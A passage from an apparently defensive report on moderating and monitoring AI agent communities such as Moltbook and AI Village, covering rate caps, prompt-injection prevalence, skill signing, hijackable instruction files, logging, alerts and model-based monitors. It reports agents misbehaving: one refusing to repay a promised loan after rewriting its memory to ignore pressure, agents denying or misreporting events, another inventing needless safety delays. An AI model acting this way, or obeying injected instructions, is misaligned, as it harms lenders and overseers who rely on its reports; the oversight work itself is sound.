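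| 15 agents, running from Friday 5 pm to Monday 9 am | 9,600 | 120 |
| One owner with 300 accounts, stopped after 4 hours | 12,000 | 600 |

In the last row, the owner gets 600 posts past the cap, as many as the original 15 agents made without one.

A low cap on posts would have barely affected most Moltbook agents. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted 2.19 million posts in the site's first 61 days. The median agent posted three times in all. The busiest posted 10,235 times, or about 168 times a day, and a cap of 2 a day would have limited it to 122 posts over that period. Comments need a higher cap than new posts, because an agent in a discussion may need to answer several questions.

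### Caps on Moltbook and Wikipedia

Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, which *Form Without Function* compares, contain these limits from early 2026. Moltbook may have changed them since.

- From 31 January, an agent could make 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart.
- From 8 February, an agent in its first 24 hours could make 3 posts and 20 comments and create one community.

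Ayan also mentions a technical limit of about 100 requests a minute. That would allow about 144,000 requests a day, so the limit protects the servers but does little to protect readers.

A published limit has no effect until the server enforces it, and Moltbook's comment limit probably did not work at first. Ayan counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February. At the limit of 100 comments per agent per day, that would take at least 44,000 agents, but *Form Without Function* reports at most 33,790 active on any one day. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, list one account with 31,740 comments by the same date. If the limit had been enforced from 31 January, the account could have made at most 600 of those comments from then on.

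The caps on new accounts look much more successful, but they cannot by themselves explain the drop in new agents' activity. *Form Without Function* reports that the average new agent's first-day actions fell by 88% after 8 February, from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly all of the fall was in comments, which went from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the cap of 20. Average posts hardly changed (3.8 to 3.6) and stayed above the cap of 3.

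More likely, a different kind of agent was joining. By Ayan's count, 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, and 96% of that day's posts were cryptocurrency transactions. Most such transactions were claims for new tokens. An outside service credited tokens to any account that posted a short line of code, so these agents had a reason to post but not to comment. Some may also have registered days earlier, so the cap on new accounts would no longer have applied to them.

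Wikipedia reviews each bot's editing speed during approval, so editors can later check whether the bot keeps to the rate in its application. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, owners should also keep editing speeds conservative and avoid unnecessary requests. If a bot strains the site, its owner must follow the system administrators' directions.

This works because volunteers look at every application. Moltbook could not do that for 2.9 million registered agents, but it could set a low default limit and let owners apply for a higher one.

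### One owner with many accounts

Zhang and colleagues found a group of 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name. Under Moltbook's caps for new accounts, a group of that size could publish 423 posts and 2,820 comments on its first day.

The obvious remedy is a cap per owner, shared among all their agents. The operator then has to know which agents have the same owner, and two studies of Moltbook differ widely on this. *Form Without Function* examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, found only 8 with more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Zhang and colleagues looked at behaviour instead and found that 13.7% of agents showed at least one sign of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity in the same ten-minute periods.

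The evidence from X accounts is weaker, because Moltbook's limit of one agent per account gives people who want a second agent a reason to open a second account. 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, which is consistent with people creating many of them only to register an agent. Some of Zhang and colleagues' signs could also have innocent explanations, since unrelated agents on the same timer are active at the same times. Even so, a per-owner cap based on X accounts would have affected only 8 owners.

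If each account has its own allowance, someone can get a larger total by registering more accounts. An operator can prevent this among accounts without a verified owner by making them all share one allowance, but a spammer could then use it up and shut out honest newcomers.

A platform can also cap copies of the same text. Accounts under 136 names posted one identical token claim 2,411 times. A server that refused every copy after the tenth would have blocked 2,401 of them without knowing who ran the accounts. The cap would also have blocked a lot of other traffic, because 51.2% of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data were exact duplicates. But a language model can easily reword a message, so the method works best against simple scripts.

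### Automatic pauses

When many accounts post at once, the site's total activity can reveal a problem that no single account does. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset built by a program that regularly polls the site, records 371,085 posts on 9 February, 18 times the median of 20,421 a day in March and April.

How soon a pause begins depends on the period over which the operator counts posts. If Moltbook had paused new posts whenever they reached five times that median, the threshold would have been about 102,000 posts a day or about 4,250 an hour. At the average rate on 9 February, posts would have reached the daily threshold after more than six and a half hours and the hourly threshold after about 17 minutes.

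However, it is hard to know what is normal on a new site. In February, Moltbook did not yet have the March and April figures to compare against, and its early traffic came in bursts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that six hours contained 54.8% of all posts in a crawl of 15,083 accounts. A simple alarm would probably have stopped the whole site repeatedly while it was growing.

A narrower pause does less harm if the alarm turns out to be false. On 9 February, Moltbook could have held only posts from accounts less than a day old, or only posts formatted as token claims, and let everyone else keep posting.

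A short waiting time between posts is enough to stop a flood from one account. *When Agents Talk* describes 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January, part of a campaign that used two account names and probably had one operator. A limit of one post per account per minute would have let through at most two of them.

### Which posts agents read

The exposure formula counts every post equally, but a post that nobody reads does little harm. So an operator also has to consider reach, which depends on how the site sorts its posts.

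Wilson and colleagues' agents fetched the 25 newest posts on each visit. At 20,421 posts a day, those would cover less than two minutes, so an agent visiting about every 20 minutes would miss more than 90% of what others publish. When posts are sorted by newest, whoever posts most gets the most readers. An agent that fetched the newest posts during the flood on 31 January would have received almost nothing but flood posts.

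If a page ranks posts by popularity, an attacker needs votes or comments to get a post seen. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's "hot" page creates a feedback loop by showing posts that already have a lot of engagement, which brings them more.

Attention on Moltbook is certainly very concentrated:

- *Form Without Function*, with data up to 9 March, reports that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes and that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes.
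- Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts had 96.64% of upvotes.
- Over eight months, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that 0.49% of posts held roughly 62% of all comments.

The early vote counts are unreliable. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, although they observed only 27,269 agents. *Form Without Function* later found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes. A flaw in the voting system may have inflated the early counts, since one popular post explained how to exploit it.

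Votes also did little to hold back harmful posts. *Form Without Function* reports that the ten agents with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Downvotes made up less than 1% of votes on posts across the site, whereas they typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. Agents did favour longer posts, with long posts averaging 15.8 upvotes and short ones 3.0 in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, but an attacker can easily write a long post.

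What a platform displays may matter more for agents than for people. Li and colleagues tried to predict which communities an agent would join next. Recommending the most popular communities worked better than several methods designed to learn each agent's preferences, and adding the agents' self-descriptions did not help.

An operator can make reach harder to manipulate by counting one vote per verified owner, ignoring votes from new accounts and capping votes per hour. But these measures favour established accounts, and newcomers to Moltbook already get little attention.

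Reach is also a good guide to which posts people should review. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia singled out 0.49% of posts, each with at least 100 comments. These 20,564 posts averaged about 85 a day, which one person could read. But waiting for the 100th comment would be too late, because about half of the Moltbook posts that get comments get their first within a minute. The software should therefore stop promoting a fast-rising post until a person has read it.

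### How common harmful instructions are

An agent that reads a forum can take instructions from it, so posts can be dangerous even when nobody finds them offensive. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) was the first study to measure this on Moltbook, and it looked for language that might lead another agent to act. Two other studies searched for attacks or harmful content.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
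|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents | A list of words and phrases such as "run", "use" and "should" | 18.4% of posts contained action-inducing language |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January to 5 February | Text patterns typical of attacks | 15,915 possible attacks, about 3% of posts and comments |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | A language model sorted posts; a security expert reviewed those it marked as malicious | 18.28% of posts were harmful, including 1.48% that were malicious |

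The two figures of about 18% measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. Manik and Wang counted any post with at least one word or phrase from their list, so harmless advice on saving notes would qualify. Most harmful posts in *When Agents Talk* were in its "manipulative" category (12.88% of all posts), where the human reviewers disagreed with the model most often.

The 1.48% figure is the most useful for security because an expert checked it. The 3,378 posts it represents included scams, attempts to steal credentials, and instructions to run commands on the owner's machine, install untrusted software or send the agent's traffic through a stranger's server. If malicious posts were spread evenly, an agent that read 10,000 posts a week (25 in each of 400 sessions) would see about 148 of them. The true share could be higher, since *Form Without Function* classed 7.2% of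 posts and comments as malicious, using software that compared each one with labelled examples.

The studies measured only agents' replies, not how often agents carried out the instructions. An agent can say it will follow an instruction and then not do so, or it can follow one without replying.

Manik and Wang used keywords to sort the replies into endorsements, warnings, toxic comments and everything else. Most fell into the last group. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation. It would be a weak safeguard, though, because their sample had only one comment for every seven posts, so most action-inducing posts presumably got no reply.

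In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 7.5% of replies to attack posts were defensive, while 4.9% were compliant and 17.0% treated the post as a philosophical question. Many of the most popular attack posts presented breaking safety rules as a form of liberation, which gave agents something to discuss.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts, with a mean of 309.3 against 51.3. Much of this gap comes from four posts with implausibly high vote counts, whose scores add up to 2.77 million. Even if all 15,915 possible attacks were separate posts, their total score would be only 4.92 million, so these four accounted for at least 56% of it. Without them, attack posts would have scored at most about 2.6 times as high as normal posts. Attack posts also received about twice as many comments, so they probably did attract more attention than normal posts,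 but much less than six times as much.

*Form Without Function* reports that ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. Ordinary caps on posts and comments would therefore reduce such material considerably, without the operator having to judge any posts.

### Screening posts and marking them as untrusted

An operator can also hold suspicious posts until someone has reviewed them. The workload depends mainly on how broadly the operator defines "suspicious". If Moltbook received 20,421 posts a day and held the 18.4% with action-inducing language, reviewers would have about 3,760 to read, which would take 63 hours at one minute each. Holding only the most dangerous 1.48% would leave about 300 posts, or five hours of work. No filter would pick out exactly the right 300, so the real workload would be larger.

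The operator cannot save much work by checking only disreputable communities, because *When Agents Talk* found harmful posts mixed into ordinary discussions of trading and agent software. Blocking every post that contains a command would also remove much of the useful content, since agent engineering is now one of the main subjects on Moltbook.

Some checks are cheap and rarely affect honest users:

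- **Secret keys.** Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. A server can refuse such a post before anyone sees it, which also protects the owner of the agent that wrote it.
- **Invisible text.** They also found 87 apparent cases of hidden instructions. A server can remove text that a web page would not display, and few honest posts would lose anything.

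The server has to screen posts itself, because a written instruction can't keep out accounts that have a financial reason to ignore it. On 14 February, Moltbook added a line to its instructions telling agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community. *Form Without Function* calls this a filter and reports that cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. But by the paper's own figures, all posts in that community fell by about 80%, so cryptocurrency's share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The share fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1% in the week after.

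Some harmful posts will get through any screening, so the operator can also mark all posts as untrusted. When an agent requests the feed, the server can put each post in a separate field with a notice that a stranger wrote it and that the agent should not follow instructions in it. This takes almost no effort, but the operator cannot enforce it. The owner's software may remove the notice, and the model may follow instructions in the post even if the notice is there.

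A label can also disappear later. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes how an agent might copy a malicious instruction from a post into its own list of recurring tasks. In its next session, the agent would treat the instruction as part of its owner's set-up, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Only the owner can prevent this, by making the agent's set-up files read-only.

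### Reviewing and signing skills

Agents also share skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability. Installing a bad skill is more dangerous than reading a bad post, because the skill stays on the machine and may have access to files and passwords. *Form Without Function* found that 48.4% of all links in posts and comments led to ClawHub, a site that distributes skills for OpenClaw.

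Developers can sign skills the same way agents sign requests. The owner's software then refuses to install any package altered after signing, so an attacker cannot pass off a modified copy as the original. A signature does not show that the skill is safe, because a malicious developer can sign a malicious skill.

Someone therefore has to review the skill as well, and the signature should cover the exact version they reviewed. Every update then needs another review, because a developer could otherwise publish a harmless version, gain users and add something harmful later. Repeated reviews delay urgent fixes and may discourage hobbyists, who write many of the skills but cannot pay for an audit.

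Irregular also proposes that each skill come with a list of the access it needs. A weather skill, for example, would need access to one weather service and no permission to write files. The agent's software would block anything else and log the attempt. This limits the damage from a bad skill that passed review, but Irregular warns that skills that are harmless alone can still do harm in combination. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private mail and another that publishes posts could make that mail public.

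A forum operator can block links to unreviewed skills and downloads from unknown addresses, but the maker of the agent software has to check signatures and enforce the access lists. None of these measures protects against harmful instructions in ordinary posts, which can reach an agent without anything being installed.

### Instruction files that agents fetch repeatedly

Moltbook is itself a skill, and its design let the operator instruct every connected agent directly. Goldberg explains in *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* that agents downloaded the site's skill file every four hours and replaced their local copy with it. They also fetched a separate file with the routine for each visit, and from 5 February Moltbook told them to fetch it every 30 minutes. OpenClaw has since changed its timer, but a scheduled job that fetches instructions from the same address would have the same weakness.

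Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the routine to tell agents not to post just because time had passed since their last post. *Form Without Function* reports that posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616, but it had only four days of data after the change, and other causes may have contributed. Still, editing the file was clearly a powerful way to influence agents, and in this case Moltbook used it to reduce spam.

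Anyone who took over the file could use it just as effectively to cause harm. Their instructions would reach every agent on the 30-minute schedule within half an hour, probably before anyone had responded. Posting caps, ranking and screening would not stop these instructions, because they would come from the platform itself. Irregular makes the same point about a dishonest maintainer, who would not need to break into anything.

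Owners can protect themselves by fixing the version of the file, which programmers call pinning. The owner reads the file once and saves a copy that the agent cannot change, and the agent follows only that copy. A separate program alerts the owner when the published file differs from the saved copy. The agent keeps using the saved copy until the owner has read and accepted the new text.

The work involved seems modest. *Form Without Function* identified six changes that could affect behaviour across 41 archived copies of Moltbook's files from about five weeks. That is roughly one change a week, although the archive may have missed some. By comparison, an agent on the 30-minute schedule would have fetched its routine 336 times a week.

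Pinning can also leave an agent with outdated instructions. On 25 February, Moltbook added its arithmetic test to the skill file. An agent pinned to the previous version would have lacked the instructions for completing the test, and its new posts would have stayed hidden. Pinning could delay a security fix in the same way.

An operator can make pinning practical by numbering each version, listing what changed and keeping the old version working for a week or two. It can also require two people to approve every edit, and can release each edit to a few agents first. Signing the file helps if an attacker takes over the web address, but not if the attacker also has the signing key or works for the platform. A pinned copy protects the agent in those cases too, as long as the owner reads each new version before accepting it.

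## Monitoring agents: what to record and how much to review

Permissions, approval steps and posting caps all let some harmful actions through, and an organiser can find those only by checking records. Reviewing the records takes far more time than making them. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the agent of that name took 191,603 computer actions in 1,643 active hours, or about 117 an hour. At that rate, the 27 agents in AI Village would take about 25,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 70 hours to review them.

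A workable system records nearly everything, alerts a person to a few kinds of event, and has someone read a small sample of the rest.

### What to record

| Record | Details to keep | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and votes | Text, time, later edits and deletions | Everyone, though deleted posts only the platform operator and the experiment organiser |
| Private messages | Sender, recipient, full text | The operator of the site that carries them; the experiment organiser across all sites |
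| Tool use | Each command, its result, and what the agent had just read | Only the experiment organiser |
| Memory and configuration | Old text, new text, time of the change | Only the experiment organiser |
| Spending | Amount, recipient, any attached message, balance, debts | Each site sees its own payments; only the experiment organiser can compare them with the transcript |
| Complaints | Text, channel, time, who answered | Whoever receives them |

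On Moltbook, the records marked "only the experiment organiser" are on the owners' machines, if anyone keeps them at all.

Records of tool use should include forms an agent fills in on websites, which a log of emails and posts would miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), drawing on coverage by The Verge, describes an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

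Organisers should keep every version of an agent's memory. Binksmith explains that when an AI Village agent's memory grows too long, the software has the agent write a shorter version, and the earlier wording disappears from the prompt. Mistakes can survive this process even after someone has corrected them. Kozobarich describes a game in which the agents voted one agent out after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure had been real, yet another agent still recorded in its memory that the one voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An organiser who corrects an agent in the chat should later check what the agent wrote in its memory.

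The software should keep these records automatically, where the agents cannot edit them. Agents are also poor judges of what a log proves. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted that it was a saboteur and then denied saying so. It kept denying this even after another agent produced the timestamped message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession eventually apologised for spreading unverified information.

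### The Manifold loan

A loan that went wrong in August 2026 shows how these records fit together. AI Village's organisers had given Claude Opus 4.6 the goal of collecting as much play money (mana, written Ṁ) as possible on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The agent started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000, which Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed from a Manifold user.

The most detailed account is *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, which an outside observer, floomf2653, wrote using the Village's public replay. All times are Pacific.

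- **5 August.** Opus 4.6 wrote that it absolutely intended to repay.
- **6 August, 11:51 am.** The agent had bet on the tennis player Sinner and wrongly believed that he had won two Grand Slam titles. Around this time it realised its mistake. Its written reasoning noted that the loan was due the next day and that it might have to sell the bets at a loss.
- **1:55 pm.** Someone broke into its Manifold account and sent most of its mana away.
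- **2:24 pm.** An intermediary asked, through Opus 4.5, that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said the intermediary could email it directly.
- **3:16 pm.** The intermediary had by now written to Opus 4.6 directly on Manifold. GLM-5.2, an agent with the goal of improving AI wellbeing, warned that this was a change of channel to repeat a refused demand.
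- **3:24 pm.** GLM-5.2 concluded that the messages were a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the other agents.
- **3:57 pm.** Opus 4.6 edited its memory. The line "IGNORE ALL SPAM" became "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".
- **7 August, 12:07 pm.** It refused to repay, even if someone gave it the full amount, because sending Ṁ5,150 would contradict its goal.

The refusal at 2:24 pm was sensible, since the request was second-hand and came half an hour after a theft. GLM-5.2's first warning was much less sensible, because GLM-5.2 treated direct contact as evidence of manipulation even though Opus 4.6 had just invited the intermediary to make contact directly.

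By the next morning Opus 4.6 could probably have paid its debt. Three of the agents wrote in a draft post that its balance was more than Ṁ5,800 and that users had spontaneously repaired the damage from the theft. But floomf2653 points out that sending a message on Manifold costs Ṁ10, and many of these users were paying to tell the agent to honour its debt. One attached Ṁ5,000 for that purpose. A record of the balance alone would have supported the agents' version, so a spending log should include the messages attached to payments.

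Opus 4.5 then became confused as well. It had told only two of its three contacts about Opus 4.6's refusal. On 7 August it reread its conversation with the third, found a request for repayment that it did not remember sending, and suspected someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation because it fitted the supposed campaign. The agents' draft listed the impersonation as an established incident.

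AI Digest, which runs the Village, has also covered the episode. AI Digest lists a first-person report titled *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*, whose subtitle matches the outside account: the agent borrowed from a stranger, bet everything on tennis and refused to pay. Its pages on the individual agents differ from the outside account mainly in what they include. (Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote those summaries, so they may contain mistakes.)

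- AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* explains the break-in. Someone stole the agent's access token from a file that any user of the machine could read, took Ṁ1,765 and later returned it.
- The same page reports that Opus 4.6 bet against its own repayment on Manifold, which floomf2653 does not mention.
- It does not mention GLM-5.2's warnings. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* leaves out the loan altogether.
- The page on Opus 4.5 notes the claim of impersonation and adds that a reader later disputed it.

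floomf2653 thinks the break-in led directly to GLM-5.2's warnings, the memory change and the refusal. The timing fits, since the memory changed 33 minutes after the second warning. But Opus 4.6 gave its goal as the reason for refusing. It had been told to collect as much mana as possible, which is an obvious reason to keep borrowed mana, and its bet gave it another. GLM-5.2's framing probably made the refusal easier, but the agent might well have refused without it.

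### Which alerts would have caught it

| Turning point | Alert |
|---|---|
| Borrowing ten times its starting balance | Any loan or promise to pay |
| False belief about the tennis results | A mismatch between the agent's notes and Manifold's own data on its bets |
| Access token in a readable file | A secret key in any file that other users can open |
| Theft of Ṁ1,765 | Money leaves the account with no matching command in the transcript |
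| "Pressure campaign" warning | Several people complain about the same agent within a few hours |
| Memory change | A new or altered line that tells the agent to ignore people |
| Bet against its own repayment | The agent bets on its own conduct |
| Refusal | The agent declines to pay a debt it has promised to repay |

This list was harder to foresee than it looks in hindsight, but several of the alerts would take little effort to set up and would rarely be wrong. For example, a payment with no matching command is almost always an error or a theft. The organisers could have caught one because they had both the account and the transcript, while Manifold saw only a valid token.

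The memory alert would probably have been the most useful. It would have come 20 hours before the refusal, so even someone who checked memory changes once a day, first thing in the morning, would have seen it in time. The number of entries makes review difficult. An agent that takes 117 actions an hour and saves notes every 40 actions makes about 23 memory entries in an eight-hour day, and 27 such agents would make about 630. The software would have to pick out the few entries that contain words such as "ignore", "never" or "do not trust", and show the old line beside the new one. A reviewer who saw only the new wording, "IGNORE ALL SPAM", might not have realised how much had changed, because it sounds harmless.

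An alert on GLM-5.2's warnings would have worked less well. By 3:16 pm GLM-5.2 had counted 58 instances of "Pattern 14", its label for this kind of manipulation, and a reviewer who had received the first 57 might not have read the next one carefully. Complaints from people are a better signal here. Several Manifold users were asking for repayment of the same debt, and a reviewer could have quickly confirmed from the transcript that the debt was real.

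Another agent with the same goal avoided most of these problems. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Sol kept a public ledger with a receipt for every trade and turned down a loan from a spectator. When Sol later audited all 558 of its bets, it found 20 losses, worth Ṁ186, that Manifold's payout feed had never shown because those bets had paid nothing. Any check on an agent's money should therefore start from the complete list of transactions.

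Sol also took its own checks too far. By August it was waiting 11 minutes at a time for safety reasons it had invented, and it hardly traded. After outsiders and an administrator complained, it admitted that its controls were defeating its goal and made 16 trades the same afternoon. An organiser can avoid some of this by having software keep the ledger, so the agent doesn't have to design one.

### How many flags a classifier raises

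A platform operator has no transcripts to compare with payments, so it mostly relies on software that classifies posts as harmful or harmless. Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts a day and 20 of them (0.2%) are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 20 = 18
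- False flags: 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200
- Total: about 218 flags, of which 8% are right

At two minutes each, the flags would take more than seven hours to review, and two harmful posts would still be missed every day. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Flags a day | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 18 | 8% |
| Catches every harmful post | 220 | 20 | 9% |
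| Wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 2% | 68 | 18 | 27% |
| 1.48% of posts are harmful | 330 | 133 | 40% |

Reducing false flags cuts the reviewer's workload by more than two-thirds, while catching more harmful posts barely changes it. The last row uses the share of posts that a security company found to be malicious in Moltbook's early weeks. The classifier is no better there, but its flags are five times as likely to be right because malicious posts are more common, so an operator cannot judge a classifier by its results on another site.

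A second classifier could check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 20 flags would remain, and 16 of them would be correct. But two classifiers are likely to misclassify many of the same posts, such as those where a security researcher quotes an attack, so the gain would be smaller. Grouping flags by account also saves time, because a reviewer can judge 30 near-identical posts at once.

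The operator also needs to know what the classifier misses, but a random sample of unflagged posts is unlikely to show this. Only two of the 9,782 posts that the classifier did not flag are harmful, so a random sample of 299 would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. A better method is to run a few hundred known harmful posts through the classifier without publishing them, and count how many it catches.

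### How many actions to sample

Alerts find only what somebody thought of in advance. Random sampling can find other problems, provided they are fairly common. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of actions, the chance that a random sample of n actions includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of actions, a reviewer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

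which means 299 actions. At one minute each, that is about five hours of reading. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by p, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of actions takes about 3,000.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises the behaviour every time. A reviewer who notices it only half the time needs to check 598 actions. The sample must also be random. At 117 actions an hour, 299 consecutive actions cover about two and a half hours of one agent's work, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing about the other 26 agents or the rest of the week.

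The memory change that was the turning point in the loan was a single action among perhaps 25,000 that day, so a random sample of 299 would have had about a 1% chance of including it. Organisers need sampling for everyday faults, such as invented facts in messages, and alerts for rare events that can do damage even if they happen only once.

### Review by another model

No person can read 25,000 actions a day, but organisers could have another model read them. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this works for some tasks and fails badly on others, and that some of these failures would persist even with a better model.

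*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested model-based monitors on transcripts of agents using tools, with lengths from 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors saw one transcript at a time, their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, which is about chance. The test's design guaranteed this result, because good and bad behaviour produced exactly the same distribution of text. With equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two distributions differ. Here TV was 0, so no monitor, however capable, could do better than 50%.

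Monitors did better when they received a pair of transcripts and a rule, but not reliably. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results didn't predict this. The average across all seven declined smoothly with length, which hid the sharp drop in these two. An organiser should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, on transcripts as long as those its agents produce.

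A May 2026 paper also found that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 became significantly worse at classifying transcripts when they were long, according to PulseAugur's *Opus-4.6*, a page on a news aggregator. The page gives no figures, and newer models may do better.

The loan shows why a monitor may need more than one transcript. Opus 4.6 owed the money, but a monitor can see that only by also reading the promise of 5 August. In the later transcript alone, its refusal to send all its mana on a stranger's word looks like good security practice. Along with the transcript, a monitor should receive the agent's standing rules, its open promises and any recent complaints.

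GLM-5.2 was in effect an unofficial monitor. It sent its conclusions, including mistaken ones, straight to the agents it was watching, which acted on them and wrote them down. Kozobarich observes that when several agents in the Village reach the same interpretation, they begin to treat their agreement as evidence. A model that monitors agents should report to a person and stay out of the agents' chat. If an organiser uses two such models, neither should see the other's verdict before giving its own.

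Models have done better in AI Village when checking specific claims against a source:

- Sol examined 38 forecasts that Kimi K3 had marked as correct and found that 13 had already come true when Kimi made them.
- Sol also found that Grok's "7,599,000 tips" was a label and not a count.
- In a later project, GLM-5.2 checked quoted excerpts character by character, and caught duplicates and outdated files that would have deleted other agents' work.

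GLM-5.2 was much worse at noticing that a project had lost its purpose. It spent the autumn turning research papers into numbered "patterns" about AI wellbeing and had published 81,364 by 6 November. Another agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, certified the milestones. These anecdotes come from AI Digest's machine-written summaries, but they suggest a sensible division of work. A model can check whether a message matches its source, and a person should decide whether the agent should send such messages at all.

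An organiser can also stage situations to see how its agents respond, but models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Agents' own reports are an even weaker substitute for monitoring. Opus 4.6 wrote a frank account of the loan only on the last day set aside for reflection after the goal had ended, and it had to use the Village's history to find out what had happened.

### A daily review that one person can finish

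The following plan is for an organiser with 27 agents. The volumes are illustrative, and the organiser would adjust the alerts to fit the time available for review.

| Check | Items a day | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts (unexplained payments, exposed keys) | 2 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Complaints | 5 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Memory changes picked out by software | 20 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
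| Most serious flags from a model | 30 | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Random sample of actions | 60 | 1 minute | 60 minutes |

This takes 2 hours and 45 minutes. Urgent alerts should reach someone at once, while everything else can wait for a fixed time each day. The random sample adds up to 300 actions over a five-day week, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of actions.

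Monitoring also requires someone willing to act on what they read. Binksmith reports that AI Village's staff strongly avoid intervening and, after the opening message, typically send one to four steering messages a week. This suits their aim of watching what agents do by themselves, but it means an alert about the loan might have reached someone who preferred to see what happened next. An organiser should decide beforehand which alerts call for action, especially where outsiders could lose something.

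If the reviewer regularly fails to finish the review, the organiser should run fewer agents or run them for fewer hours. Otherwise, unread alerts will pile up, and the records will make it look as if someone is overseeing the agents when nobody is.

### Publishing transcripts

Outsiders can review some of the records. AI Village shows its agents' chat, written reasoning and memory on a public replay page, and has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study the transcripts. AI Village also runs a research stream where participants can use thousands of hours of this material to design and test a better monitoring system.

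The loan is a good argument for publication. Three agents had drafted a report claiming that an impersonation took place and that friendly users repaired the damage. An unpaid reader with a few days' experience of the project used timestamps from the replay to show that both claims were wrong. Anyone can check the reader's work too. For instance, the reader wrote that GLM-5.2 was watching Opus 4.6's account on 5 August, but the linked timestamp is for 6 August.

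However, volunteers cannot replace an organiser's own review. They review what interests them, and a quarrel over money attracts more attention than a hundred slightly inaccurate emails. Their corrections also tend to come after the damage is done.

Publishing in real time can also affect the events. floomf2653 was sure that Manifold users were reading Opus 4.6's reasoning as they traded, because the odds on repayment swung wildly. If so, people could profit from knowing the agent's intentions before it acted. A live feed might also show a password or key before anyone notices. A delay of a day or two would prevent most of this, but organisers would lose any warnings from people who watch live.

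### The privacy of people in transcripts

Transcripts contain messages from people who never joined an experiment. Someone who emails an agent may expect a machine to read the message, but not thousands of strangers. In the loan case, floomf2653 used the real handles of the Manifold users involved and apologised, explaining that it was hard to give an accurate account otherwise. Agents can also create privacy risks themselves. Opus 4.5 admitted that it had published a reader's name without asking, and a feedback page that GLM-5.2 built for people needed a privacy fix, which one of them requested.

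An organiser can reduce these risks without giving up publication:

- Tell people early. The label on an agent's profile and first message can add that conversations with it may become public, and give a private address for anyone who does not want that.
- Replace names before release. Software can give each person a fixed label, such as "Lender" or "Intermediary", so that readers can still follow who said what. The organiser keeps the list of real names separately.
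- Paraphrase or remove sensitive messages. A label does not hide someone whose exact words a reader can find with a search engine.
- Publish in two tiers. Everyone can see the agents' actions and public posts, while private messages go only to researchers who agree not to identify people.
- Set a date for deleting the unedited originals. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but afterwards nobody can check whether the edited version left out something important, so the date should fall well after the period for complaints.

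Software that removes names will miss some identifying information, particularly nicknames and details such as an employer or a home town. A person should read the private messages in any episode that the organiser plans to write about, and ask the people involved before quoting them.

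## Stopping an agent and repairing harm

When a reviewer finds that an agent has done harm, someone has to stop it and then put things right, in roughly this order:

1. Halt the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Preserve the records.
4. Tell the people affected.
5. Correct or remove what it published.
6. Find the cause.
7. Decide whether it may return, and on what terms.

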